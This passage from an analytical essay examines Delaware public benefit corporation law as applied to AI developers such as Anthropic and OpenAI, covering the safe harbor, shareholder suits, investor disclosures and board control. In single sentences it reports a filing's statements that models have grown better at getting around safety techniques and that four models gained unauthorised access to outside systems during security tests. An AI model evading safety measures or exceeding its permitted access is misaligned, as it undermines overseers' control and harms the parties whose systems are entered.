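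MPower's directors would also probably have won even if it had been an ordinary corporation. Cook said he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against them without the safe harbor, because of MPower's exculpation term and the 2025 amendment. Any Delaware company can rely on both.

### The delayed launch under section 365

Suppose the developer with the dangerous model were a PBC. The six-month delay would still cost $3 billion in profit, and launching on time would still carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe, which gives shareholders an expected loss of $500 million. If the catastrophe would also do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, the expected loss for the rest of the world is $10 billion.

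The directors of an ordinary corporation could count that $10 billion only to the extent that it would eventually hurt shareholders, while the directors of a PBC have to consider all of it. If they decide that $10.5 billion of expected harm is worse than $3 billion of lost profit, they can say so in the minutes. They don't have to make the comparison in dollars. Another board could look at the same figures and decide to launch.

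This openness is most of what the statute adds to the business judgment rule. The conditions are otherwise so similar that a summary by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026), calls the safe harbor a "statutory business judgment rule". But an admission that could be evidence of bad faith at an ordinary corporation suggests, at a PBC, that the directors were doing their job. A PBC's lawyer would therefore not advise them to leave the hospitals out of the minutes, and might ask for more detail about them.

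The safe harbor should also help directors get a lawsuit dismissed early, at the demand requirement. Disinterested directors who had read the test results and openly delayed the model for the public's sake would rarely face a serious prospect of paying damages, so a shareholder who sued without first asking the board would probably lose on that ground alone.

Delaware's statute adds very little protection for a board that can honestly explain the delay as good for the company in the long run, because that board would have won in court without it.

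The statute makes a bigger difference when somebody wants to buy the company. Under Cook's reading, directors who object only to what a bidder would do with the model may accept a lower offer from a more careful bidder. Lawyers sometimes call PBC status a "sweet pill" for this reason, after the poison pill that boards use against hostile bidders. Ortutay notes that if Twitter had been a PBC, its directors might have had to consider more than the price when they sold it to Musk. Price would still have been one of the three interests, though, and a board that picks the safer bidder without asking how much money its shareholders will lose has not made an informed decision.

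The safe harbor also gives that safer bidder some protection. A shareholder who cannot win damages from the directors may sue the buyer for helping them breach their duties. Exculpation does not prevent this, because it spares the directors from paying damages but does not undo the breach. Under the safe harbor the directors have committed no breach, so the buyer cannot have helped them commit one. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* advises companies to keep this in mind when they plan deals. By the same logic, the safe harbor should defeat a request for a court order to release the model, while exculpation would not.

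A board could easily defend a six-month delay, but it would have much more trouble defending a decision never to sell another model and to give all the company's cash to hospitals. It could say that the long-term benefit of humanity required this, but it could hardly claim to have balanced that benefit against the shareholders' interests if they ended up with nothing. A plaintiff would also call the gift a waste of the company's money.

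### Directors who fall outside the safe harbor

The safe harbor does not protect directors with a conflict of interest. A director who owns a large stake in a rival developer, for example, profits when this company's model is late. Subsection (c) does not excuse this conflict, because it covers only stock in the PBC itself. However, Cook wrote that Tilden Park's two directors were not conflicted merely because Tilden Park had chosen them, which will reassure investors who pick directors at AI developers.

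Cook did not settle who has to be free of conflicts for the damages rule in subsection (c) to apply, because the defendants had not raised that subsection. The requirement might cover only the directors who made the decision, or it might cover the whole board. If it covers the whole board, one director with a stake in a rival could deprive all the others of the rule's benefit, even after leaving the room for the vote.

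Directors also lose the safe harbor if they delay a launch on a rumour, without reading the test results or asking what the delay will cost. Ordinary law then applies, though an exculpation term would probably still spare them damages. But their minutes would show that they had not informed themselves, and Cooley expects more shareholders to demand such records before they sue, now that Cook has twice faulted plaintiffs for not doing so.

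Subsection (b) protects directors but does not mention executives, who also owe fiduciary duties. At an AI developer, the chief executive may well hold back a model without asking the board. The safe harbor also applies to "a decision", so directors who decided nothing because they never heard about a model's test results would struggle to use it. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that choosing the PBC form "is not a free pass".

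### Victims, lenders and suppliers

The safe harbor covers only claims that directors breached their fiduciary duties to the shareholders or the company. If the board releases a model and somebody uses it to shut down a hospital, injured patients may sue the company for selling an unsafe product. The company could not defend itself by showing that its directors balanced everyone's interests carefully. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. This gap in the protection gives a board that fears product liability one more reason to delay a release.

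Contracts are more likely to penalize a cautious board. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing. Some of its agreements require minimum payments no matter how little its customers buy. Anthropic warns that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others, forcing it to repay debts early and perhaps lose access to computers. A delayed launch reduces revenue immediately while these payments continue, and suppliers have no duty to consider why revenue fell.

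Anthropic could survive a six-month delay more easily than most developers because it has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer with less cash might end up like MPower, which missed one fundraising target and lost control of its board to its lenders. Section 365 would protect directors who signed a deal with lenders on those terms, but it would not stop the lenders from appointing new directors who preferred to launch.

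Investors can also negotiate their own rights before they invest. If an AI developer had given its investors the veto that MPower gave the two funds, they could stop it from hiring a more cautious chief executive. The balancing duty governs how directors use their powers, but it does not release the company from a promise to share those powers with investors.

### What warnings to investors can do

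People who buy a company's stock can sue under federal law if the company misled them, whether or not it is a PBC. Suppose the AI developer is publicly traded and tells investors in January that its new model will arrive in March, although the board has already voted to wait until September. The stock falls when the truth comes out, and people who bought in the meantime sue. They claim that they paid too much because the company misled them about the delay, and they do not need to argue that the delay itself was wrong. Any damages go to them.

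The law is strictest about the registration statement a company files before it sells stock to the public. If that document contains an important false statement, investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use that defence.

This helps explain why companies warn investors about so much. Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count. Mills puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing before its own listing. Many are ordinary warnings about costs and customers, but some are more unusual, such as the statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that their abilities may improve faster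 than it can develop matching safety measures.

Investors who read about a risk before they bought cannot easily claim that the company deceived them about it. Courts also tend not to hold a company liable for a forecast that turns out wrong if the company gave specific warnings with it. A 1995 federal law protects many such forecasts, but not those in an initial public offering. Anthropic can rely on that law for forecasts it has given investors since its listing, but only on the courts' more general rule for those in its prospectus.

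Some of these warnings would help a board that later delayed a model. On the cover of the registration statement, Anthropic tells investors that it is "required to balance" their financial interests against the other two. Anyone who bought stock after reading this would struggle to claim they were promised a company that always puts profit first. If Anthropic postpones a launch because its safeguards are not ready, it can point out that it warned investors its safety work might fall behind.

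The filing also discloses Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An investor who loses money because of that refusal will therefore find it hard to claim surprise. The refusal had already led to a dispute with the government, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the court cases end, and says customers may delay purchases or not buy.

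A warning does not excuse a company that hides what it already knows. Warning that something might happen can itself be misleading if it already has. The AI developer that promised a model for March could not defend itself with a general warning that launches may slip, because its board had already voted to delay that model. The same rule is probably one reason Anthropic described past incidents as well as future risks. Mills reports that the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems during security tests.

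Warnings to investors do not protect a company from lawsuits by anyone else. Hospital patients, for example, have not bought the stock, and their lawyers could use the prospectus as evidence that the company knew about the danger.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the filing and thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness "to pay real costs for safety" to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If he is right, shareholders could quote those passages after a long and expensive pause. The passages would not prove fraud, since a company may honestly change its plans, but the shareholders' lawyers would want to know what the directors intended when they sold the stock.

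## Who can sue, vote or complain when a board neglects the public benefit

A public benefit corporation's board can also neglect the public benefit. The developer with the dangerous model might release it on schedule without discussing the hospitals, although its charter commits it to the long-term benefit of humanity. The patients have the most reason to object, but section 365(b) gives them no claim against directors who balance interests badly. Although they can sue the company once an unsafe product has hurt them, they cannot ask a court beforehand to make the directors honour the charter.

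The rule is easy to understand when the stated beneficiary is humanity, since otherwise anyone could sue. But it leaves enforcement almost entirely to the shareholders. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a critical study of OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance, Fried and Reiter (2026) find it unclear who else could sue, apart from the state attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

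### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Section 367 of the Delaware Code also keeps most shareholders from suing to enforce the balancing duty. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. As in any derivative suit, the plaintiffs must also have owned stock when the board made the decision, and they must satisfy the demand requirement.

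Before its listing, Anthropic had very few shareholders who could meet the 2% test. It raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), which made a 2% stake worth about $19.3 billion. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. A plaintiff would have needed about 340 million shares, so even a founder could not have sued alone.

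Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026. At the $83 offer price announced the day before (Anthropic, 2026), the $2 million stake needed to sue is about 24,100 shares, or roughly one in every 700,000. A hundred employees with 241 shares each could sue together. OpenAI's PBC was worth about $500 billion after its restructuring in October 2025. While it remains unlisted, its shareholders need the full 2% to sue, or $10 billion of stock at that valuation.

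The threshold can also protect directors who favour safety. Shareholders' financial interests are one of the three interests a board must balance, so a shareholder who thinks the board gave up too much profit may need the same stake to sue. Shlensky sued the Chicago Cubs with two shares. A court would refuse to hear a balancing claim from someone who owned only two Anthropic shares, which would have cost $166 at the offer price.

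The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) preserves an earlier version of section 367 that mentioned only derivative suits. Since 2020 the threshold has applied to every kind of suit, including individual suits. A plaintiff can still try to avoid it by alleging something else, such as a conflict of interest or a misleading prospectus. But while Anthropic was private, section 367 may have protected its directors more in practice than the safe harbor did, because it kept nearly all potential plaintiffs from bringing a balancing claim. The directors lost most of that protection when the company listed its shares.

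### What a successful suit could achieve

A shareholder who won would probably not recover any money from the directors. Exculpation would normally protect them from damages, and the damages rule in section 365(c) stops a plaintiff from avoiding exculpation by calling a failure to balance disloyal. Even without these protections, damages in a derivative suit compensate the company for its losses. A company that launches a dangerous model on time may have made $3 billion from the launch, and it has no losses to recover unless something has already gone wrong.

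The remaining remedy is a court order. A judge could tell the board to consider the hospitals and decide again, but would be very reluctant to dictate the outcome. The directors might read the test results, discuss them for an afternoon and launch anyway. The safe harbor would protect that decision if a single sensible person could agree with it.

A court order may also come too late. An outside shareholder will usually learn about a launch when the company announces it. The shareholder can ask for the board's records to find out whether the directors discussed the public benefit, but must give the company five business days to answer before going to court over them. A judge could still order a company that sells access to its model over the internet to switch it off, but no order will recover a model that the company has published for anyone to download.

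*A Strong First Step* (2026), a law review article on PBCs, points out that judges defer to directors whether they are sued for paying too little attention to profit or too much. Courts that deferred to Wrigley's decision about floodlights are unlikely to second-guess a PBC board's decision about hospitals. A plaintiff would have the best case against directors who never weighed profit against other interests, because the court would have no judgment to defer to. The plaintiffs against MPower Financing might have argued this, but Cook dismissed their case partly because they had not alleged it in their complaint.

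### Whether shareholders would want to sue

The shareholders who can sue would usually lose money if they won. Suppose an investor holds $2 million of stock in the imaginary developer, which is worth $500 billion. A six-month delay would cost the company $3 billion, and the investor's share of that is $12,000. The delay would also remove a one-in-a-thousand chance that a catastrophe destroys the company, which would save the investor an expected $2,000. A suit that forced the delay would therefore leave the investor $10,000 poorer, before legal fees.

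No ordinary investor would sue on those terms, but $10,000 is a small price for a charity or a rich person who worries about AI. They can sell the $2 million of stock afterwards, though its price may fall. A campaign group that wanted to be able to sue Anthropic could therefore buy a stake now and wait, since it would have to own the stock before the board made the decision it wanted to challenge. No campaign group could have afforded this before the listing.

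Larger shareholders have more complicated motives. Amazon and Google own non-voting stock in Anthropic, and the statute counts non-voting shares. Google also sells competing models and might gain from a delay, so a judge would want to know whose interests a Google lawsuit served. Anthropic has put the 846.8 million shares that Lichtenberg mentions, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund holds enough stock to sue, but it would be suing the company that created it, and it too has more to give away when the stock rises.

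Investors who own a little of everything are more promising plaintiffs. McRitchie argued in the Meta case that such investors suffer when one company profits by damaging the rest of the economy. He lost because an ordinary board works for its shareholders only as investors in that company. A PBC's board has to consider the damage to everyone else, so his argument would fit section 365 much better. A pension fund might even want the dangerous model delayed for purely financial reasons, if enough of the $10 billion in expected harm to the rest of the world would fall on other companies it owns. It still might not go to court over the delay.

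### What the courts have heard so far

Hardly anyone has sued a board for neglecting the public benefit. The complaint in the MPower case was about the search for a better deal, not neglect of foreign students. Some disputes may have been settled privately, but there is no Delaware ruling on what happens to directors who ignore the public benefit.

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI concerned its charitable purpose rather than the balancing duty. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and donated to it, and he accused its leaders of betraying that purpose. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late.

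Even a win for Musk would have done little to clarify section 365. His complaint concerned what the founders of a nonprofit had promised one of its donors, years before OpenAI had a PBC. He did not sue as a shareholder of the PBC or accuse its directors of balancing profit and public benefit badly. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes a brief that former OpenAI employees filed in the case through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. That brief also relied on the limits of OpenAI's original nonprofit form.

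The trial showed how little outsiders may know about a board's decisions. Former directors testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had misled them (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). If directors can be unsure what their own company is doing, a shareholder with 24,100 shares will struggle to prove what the directors knew.

### The report to shareholders

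Section 366 requires a statement to shareholders at least every two years, which is supposed to give them some of this information. The statement must include "objective factual information", but the board chooses the objectives and standards and judges the results itself.

A board could make publishing a safety policy its objective, publish one, and report complete success, even though the policy might have let the hospital model through. Because a report can cover two years, shareholders may read about a decision long after the model has reached the public. Section 366 sets no penalty for a late or evasive report, but investors who relied on a false one might sue the company for fraud.

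Vague charters make the reports harder to check. *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) examined the stated purposes of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of them too vague to have much legal effect. Anthropic's is also too vague, since nobody can count progress towards "the long-term benefit of humanity" the way a shareholder can count MPower's loans to foreign students. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

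### Voting to stop being a PBC

A board can also ask the shareholders to remove the public benefit from the charter. Delaware dropped the two-thirds requirement from section 363 in 2020, so ordinary corporation law now governs this vote. The board proposes the change, and a simple majority of the votes is enough unless the charter requires more. Shareholders cannot start the process themselves, but in most companies they can elect directors who will.

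Companies could write charters that require more than a simple majority to drop PBC status or change the public benefit, but most have not. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) covers the nineteen PBCs that had listed their stock by the end of 2023, excluding those that went public by merging with a shell company. It compares each one's charter with those of twenty ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been listed for as long. As Variant's essay noted, only four of the nineteen PBCs had such a requirement. Thirteen of the other fifteen did require a larger majority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers evidently knew how to protect a term this way.

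Dammann thinks the law firms' inexperience may explain the weak commitments. Most of the firms had taken only one PBC public, and the more experienced ones wrote stronger commitments. He therefore asks legislators to wait before tightening the statute. His explanation is charitable, since founders and investors may also have wanted commitments they could easily escape, and a correlation among nineteen companies cannot rule that out. The PBCs' environmental and social performance scores also did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary companies.

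Nine of the nineteen had multiple classes of voting stock, which can keep founders in control and so protect the mission as long as the founders care about it. Anthropic has gone much further in using stock classes to protect its mission.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic has five classes of stock. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
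| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

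The board has seven seats. The founders' share carries the right to fill three, and the Trust fills three others by itself. Control of the seventh is shared, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report. The Trust nominates this director, but the board's nominating committee can refuse the choice and let the employees vote on it. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove the director without alleging misconduct.

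Three directors elected by the founders and one preferred by the employees would make a majority of four. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they want. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. The trustees will choose who fills the empty fifth seat.

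Public shareholders can do very little. Anthropic warns in its registration statement, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that their votes will generally not affect any result. If most of the founders cannot agree, the founders' share votes in the same proportions as the public's, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days. The public would then have much more say over the three board seats that the founders now fill, but the Trust would still elect the majority.

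If the board neglects the public benefit, the Trust is the obvious body to object. It can elect different directors without proving anything to a judge. It probably could not sue under section 367, because its single share is far less than 2% of the company and has no financial rights that would make it worth $2 million. The founders can change who holds three board seats. They also have enough votes to end the company's PBC status if the charter requires only a majority, but the board would first have to propose it, and the Trust's directors could refuse. Fried and Reiter, who studied the charter in force before the listing, say in one comparison with OpenAI that the Trust can veto a change to the stated benefit and in another that it cannot.

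Much of this depends on how independent the Trust's directors are. In April 2026, according to Fried and Reiter, one of its four directors was Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) records that by October she held a seat that the ordinary shareholders filled, and one of the Trust's seats was vacant. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie between the six remaining directors.

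### Whether votes protect directors better than the law does

Voting control probably protects a director who wants to delay a launch more than the PBC statute does. A suit over an ordinary delay would most likely fail at any Delaware company, but investors who lose $3 billion can often vote the directors out. They can't at Anthropic, where a hedge fund that bought every publicly owned share still couldn't replace a single director as long as the founders voted together.

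Founders can get this protection without making their company a PBC. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, an ordinary corporation, through stock with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. If Anthropic's founders had wanted only secure board seats, they could have formed an ordinary company and sold the public shares with fewer votes.

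Minority shareholders can sue even when someone else holds a majority of the votes. The craigslist founders and Henry Ford both held a majority, and each lost part of a lawsuit after openly putting other aims ahead of shareholders' financial interests. PBC status helps because it lets directors admit that they are putting other aims first.

MPower had the opposite problem, since its directors won their case but had already signed away control of the board. Founders worried about both lawsuits and elections would want protection against both, as Anthropic's founders now have.

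However, voting control protects only the directors whom the people with the votes like. If the board wanted to wait and Anthropic's founders wanted to launch, the founders could replace three directors and would need the employees' help to change a fourth. Employees who own stock might well give it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission, and recalls what happened when OpenAI's board tried. In November 2023 the directors of its nonprofit fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No shareholder could vote them out, but four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left.

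### The case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter think directors with this much independence may endanger even their own cause. They study "mission guardians", people whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of a public purpose. Critics usually say guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees want their stock to rise. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen, but warn that guardians may also do too much. Nobody can fire them for a bad decision, and no one has found a way to pay them for results when the goal is as open-ended as benefiting humanity. They might hurt investors and set back the mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk".

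The name comes from what happened after Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever ran the finances and operations but agreed to a separate board for the brand, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disputes in private.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor intervened, and the board and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, although the directors had wanted to stop those sales. Unilever moved its ice cream business into a separate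 company in 2025, which partly removed Unilever from any future conflict. Gioino reports that the dispute over the brand's politics led to its chief executive losing his job and co-founder Jerry Greenfield quitting.

OpenAI is Fried and Reiter's second example. Its directors apparently fired Altman at least partly because they thought the mission demanded it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and their departure could have made the investors' stakes worthless. Altman returned, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start rival companies. Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", though he was not accusing them of doing the wrong thing.

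The argument usefully challenges the assumption that more independence always means more safety, but the evidence for it is limited. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, including Anthropic, and they acknowledge that such arrangements may work for decades or indefinitely. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes they describe.

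In both cases the guardians failed, and they may have made things somewhat worse. The Israeli company got permanent rights in place of a licence that would have expired, and OpenAI lost its most safety-minded directors. But Fried and Reiter's stronger claim, that the guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted, is doubtful. Without an independent board, Unilever would presumably have gone on selling ice cream in Israel, and without OpenAI's nonprofit directors, Altman would have stayed in his job.

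The financial damage is hard to measure too. Gioino writes that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement, and that its stock lost more than a fifth in six months. But investors also reacted badly during that period, in January 2022, to Unilever's attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, so the ice cream dispute cannot explain all of the fall.

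### Anthropic's kill switch

Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's arrangement safer for investors because of what they call a kill switch, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has not disclosed how large the majority must be, but Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who advised on the Trust, say that it rises over time. They also say that shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the Trust's terms. Fried expects the trustees to push the company towards its mission but to back off before investors become angry enough to remove them.

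The LessWrong post found no clause in the charter that lets other shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that the power must come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. The stock market listing makes it harder to say who could use this power. Fried and Reiter expected a listing to dilute the founders and make it harder for them to block other investors, but they wrote before the founders received a share that cannot be diluted. If votes under the agreement are counted as they are on most other Anthropic matters, the public's 49.9% can never be enough to remove the trustees, and investors can remove them only if the founders agree. Counting votes by ownership would give Amazon, Google and the other large investors much more influence.

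The kill switch removes some of the protection the Trust gives directors. Fried and Reiter reply that investors are unlikely to use it when humanity really is in danger, since they would share the danger and might fear public criticism. That may be true in an obvious emergency, but a one-in-a-thousand risk that led directors to delay a model would not look like one. Investors would see $3 billion in lost profit and a rival's model selling well. Even if the delay prevented a catastrophe, nobody could tell that it had.

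## Whether permission to favour safety differs from an obligation to do so

The founders of an AI developer might worry that a careful director will hold a model back and lose a lawsuit over it, and also that a careless director will release the model and face no consequences. Founders have a protective motive for choosing a legal form if they want to prevent anyone from punishing directors for favouring safety. They have a binding motive if they want someone to be able to stop or punish directors who neglect it.

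A founder may want benefit-corporation status both to protect directors who favour safety and to bind them to do so, but the two motives lead to different complaints. Suppose tests show that a model is dangerous, and the board reads the results and launches on time. A founder who wanted only to protect the directors cannot blame the legal form, because nobody threatened them. A founder who wanted to bind them would ask who could have stopped the launch. At a public benefit corporation with no special terms in its charter, that would be a shareholder with enough stock to sue, who would usually have no financial reason to do so.

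### Liberties, immunities and duties

In 1913 the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" for several legal relations, and he gave each its own name. If a director owes a shareholder a duty, the shareholder has a claim against her. If she owes no duty to avoid an action, she has a liberty to take it (Hohfeld called this a "privilege"). A power is the ability to change someone's legal position, for example by amending a charter, and a person has an immunity when others lack that power over them.

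| Part of Delaware's law | Effect | Hohfeld's term |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing duty, section 365(a) | Directors must weigh three interests | A duty to the company and its shareholders |
| Safe harbor, section 365(b) | Informed, disinterested directors may favour safety or profit | A liberty |
| Rule on outsiders, section 365(b) | People affected by the company cannot sue directors for balancing badly | No claim |
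| Damages rule, section 365(c), with an exculpation term | Directors without a conflict of interest pay no damages for failing to balance | An immunity |
| Report, section 366 | The company must report to shareholders at least every two years | A duty to shareholders |
| Threshold for suits, section 367 | Small shareholders cannot sue over the balance | No power to enforce |
| Vote to amend the charter | The board and a majority of shareholders can usually end PBC status | A power |

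A director of an ordinary corporation has a duty to seek long-term value for shareholders, so she may not give up $3 billion purely for humanity's sake. The PBC statute permits her to do so. An obligation to favour safety would be a duty owed to someone with a right to its performance. The statute does require directors to balance competing interests, but they can do that and still choose profit.

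Hospital patients have the most reason to enforce that duty, but they have no claim. Although the duty is meant to protect them, directors owe it to the shareholders, and shareholders who profit from the launch will not enforce it.

A conscientious director will value legal permission to favour safety more than exculpation from damages, because a director who relies on exculpation has still broken her duty, even though she pays nothing. Ordinary corporations could already offer exculpation, so this permission is the main thing founders gain from the PBC form.

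### A director who has to decide

A simple model shows how differently protection and penalties work. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a director votes to delay a launch if

B > c + L

where B is the value she puts on the extra safety, c is the commercial cost of waiting, and L is the legal cost she expects if she waits. All three are in the same units, which measure how much each consideration weighs with her.

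If c is 5 and L is 2, she delays only if B is above 7. Legal protection reduces L to zero, so she delays if B is above 5. Protection therefore changes the vote only of a director whose B lies between 5 and 7. A director with a B of 9 would have delayed anyway and risked the lawsuit, and one with a B of 3 would launch with or without protection.

A binding rule adds an expected penalty, F, for launching, which could be damages or the loss of the director's board seat. She now delays if B is above c + L − F. If c is 5, L is zero and F is 6, the threshold is −1, so even a director who puts no value on safety (B = 0) votes to wait.

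| Rules | L | F | She delays if B is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, no penalty | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Protection only | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Penalty only | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Protection and penalty | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| Protection, and a one-in-ten chance of the same penalty | 0 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Boards decide by majority, so protection matters most when the directors in the middle are undecided. Take a board of seven whose values of B are 1, 2, 4, 6, 6, 8 and 9. Protection raises the number who vote to delay from two to four, which is a majority. If the two directors with a B of 6 had a B of 4 instead, the vote to delay would fail with or without protection.

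The invented L of 2 is probably too high for an ordinary delay, because a lawsuit over one would most likely fail. With an L of 0.2, protection would matter only to directors between 5 and 5.2. L would be higher for a board that wants to sell the company to a safer bidder for less money. L also depends on what the director believes. If she wrongly thinks the law forbids her to give up profit, PBC status may change her vote even if it wouldn't change the result of any lawsuit.

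Penalties can also delay harmless models. If the model is harmless, a director whose B is zero is right, and the delay costs 5 without making anyone safer. Whoever imposes the penalty must be able to tell a dangerous launch from a safe one, and judges have said since Henry Ford's time that they are poorly equipped to second-guess business decisions.

### Directors who weigh safety and launch anyway

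The safe harbor reduces the legal risk of launching as well as of delaying. Suppose two AI developers, both PBCs, have identical models and test results. Each board sees the same figures as before, $3 billion in lost profit against $10.5 billion in expected harm. One board waits. The other launches, noting in its minutes that a rival will probably release a similar model within weeks, so waiting would do little to help the hospitals.

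The safe harbor's conditions don't depend on which interest the board favoured, and both decisions meet them, so a judge would probably dismiss a shareholder's suit against either board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites several scholars who doubt that such a statute can hold directors to account if they "sell out the stakeholders".

In practice, the protection helps the cautious board more. Shareholders seldom sue a board for pursuing profit, so the board that launched would hardly ever have needed a safe harbor.

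But the founders cannot limit the safe harbor to directors who share their views. If investors or employees later bring in directors who care mostly about revenue, the safe harbor protects those directors on the same terms, provided they read the test results and discuss the hospitals before deciding.

### Whether the two motives are really one

One could argue that protecting directors and binding them are parts of the same project. Under section 365(a), the board "shall" balance three interests, whereas the older constituency statutes only let it consider other people. A PBC director who never thinks about the hospitals breaks the law, however unlikely anyone is to sue her. Most directors want to obey the law, and their lawyers will tell them to discuss all three interests and keep a record. A director may learn something from that discussion that raises her B, so the duty can have some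 effect even without a penalty.

Legal protection for directors is also useful to anyone who wants to bind a board. Suppose trustees with the power to replace directors tell the board of an ordinary corporation to delay a model for humanity's sake. Directors who refuse may lose their seats, but directors who obey and give the true reason may breach their duty to shareholders. The risk of liability therefore weakens the trustees' threat of removal. Founders who want directors to follow the trustees' wishes have to free them from the shareholders' claim, and the public benefit corporation form does that.

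A founder who wants to bind the board to favour safety has good reason to choose a PBC, because directors who comply need some protection. A founder who only wants to protect directors may also choose one, so the choice alone does not reveal a founder's motive. The motives still differ, because a founder who only wants to protect directors can adopt the statute without adding anything to it.

A duty to favour safety adds very little to a permission to do so if nobody will enforce the duty. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a version of this problem. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a bad trustee to court, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries. Shareholders can enforce its terms instead, which the chapter calls "curious". They might sue trustees who damage the company, but presumably not trustees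 who let an unsafe but profitable strategy go ahead.

If nobody enforces the duty, commercial pressure will decide most close cases. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have three different legal structures, and concludes that all of them resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. Training and running AI systems costs so much that the companies must keep raising money. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the model's terms, c is large whatever the legal form. "Any tension" is too sweeping, because a safety committee at OpenAI has formally asked the company to delay models. But that committee has the power to stop a release, and section 365 alone gives no director that power.

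### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI's charter goes further than the statute. On safety and security issues, the directors of its public benefit corporation must consider only the company's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

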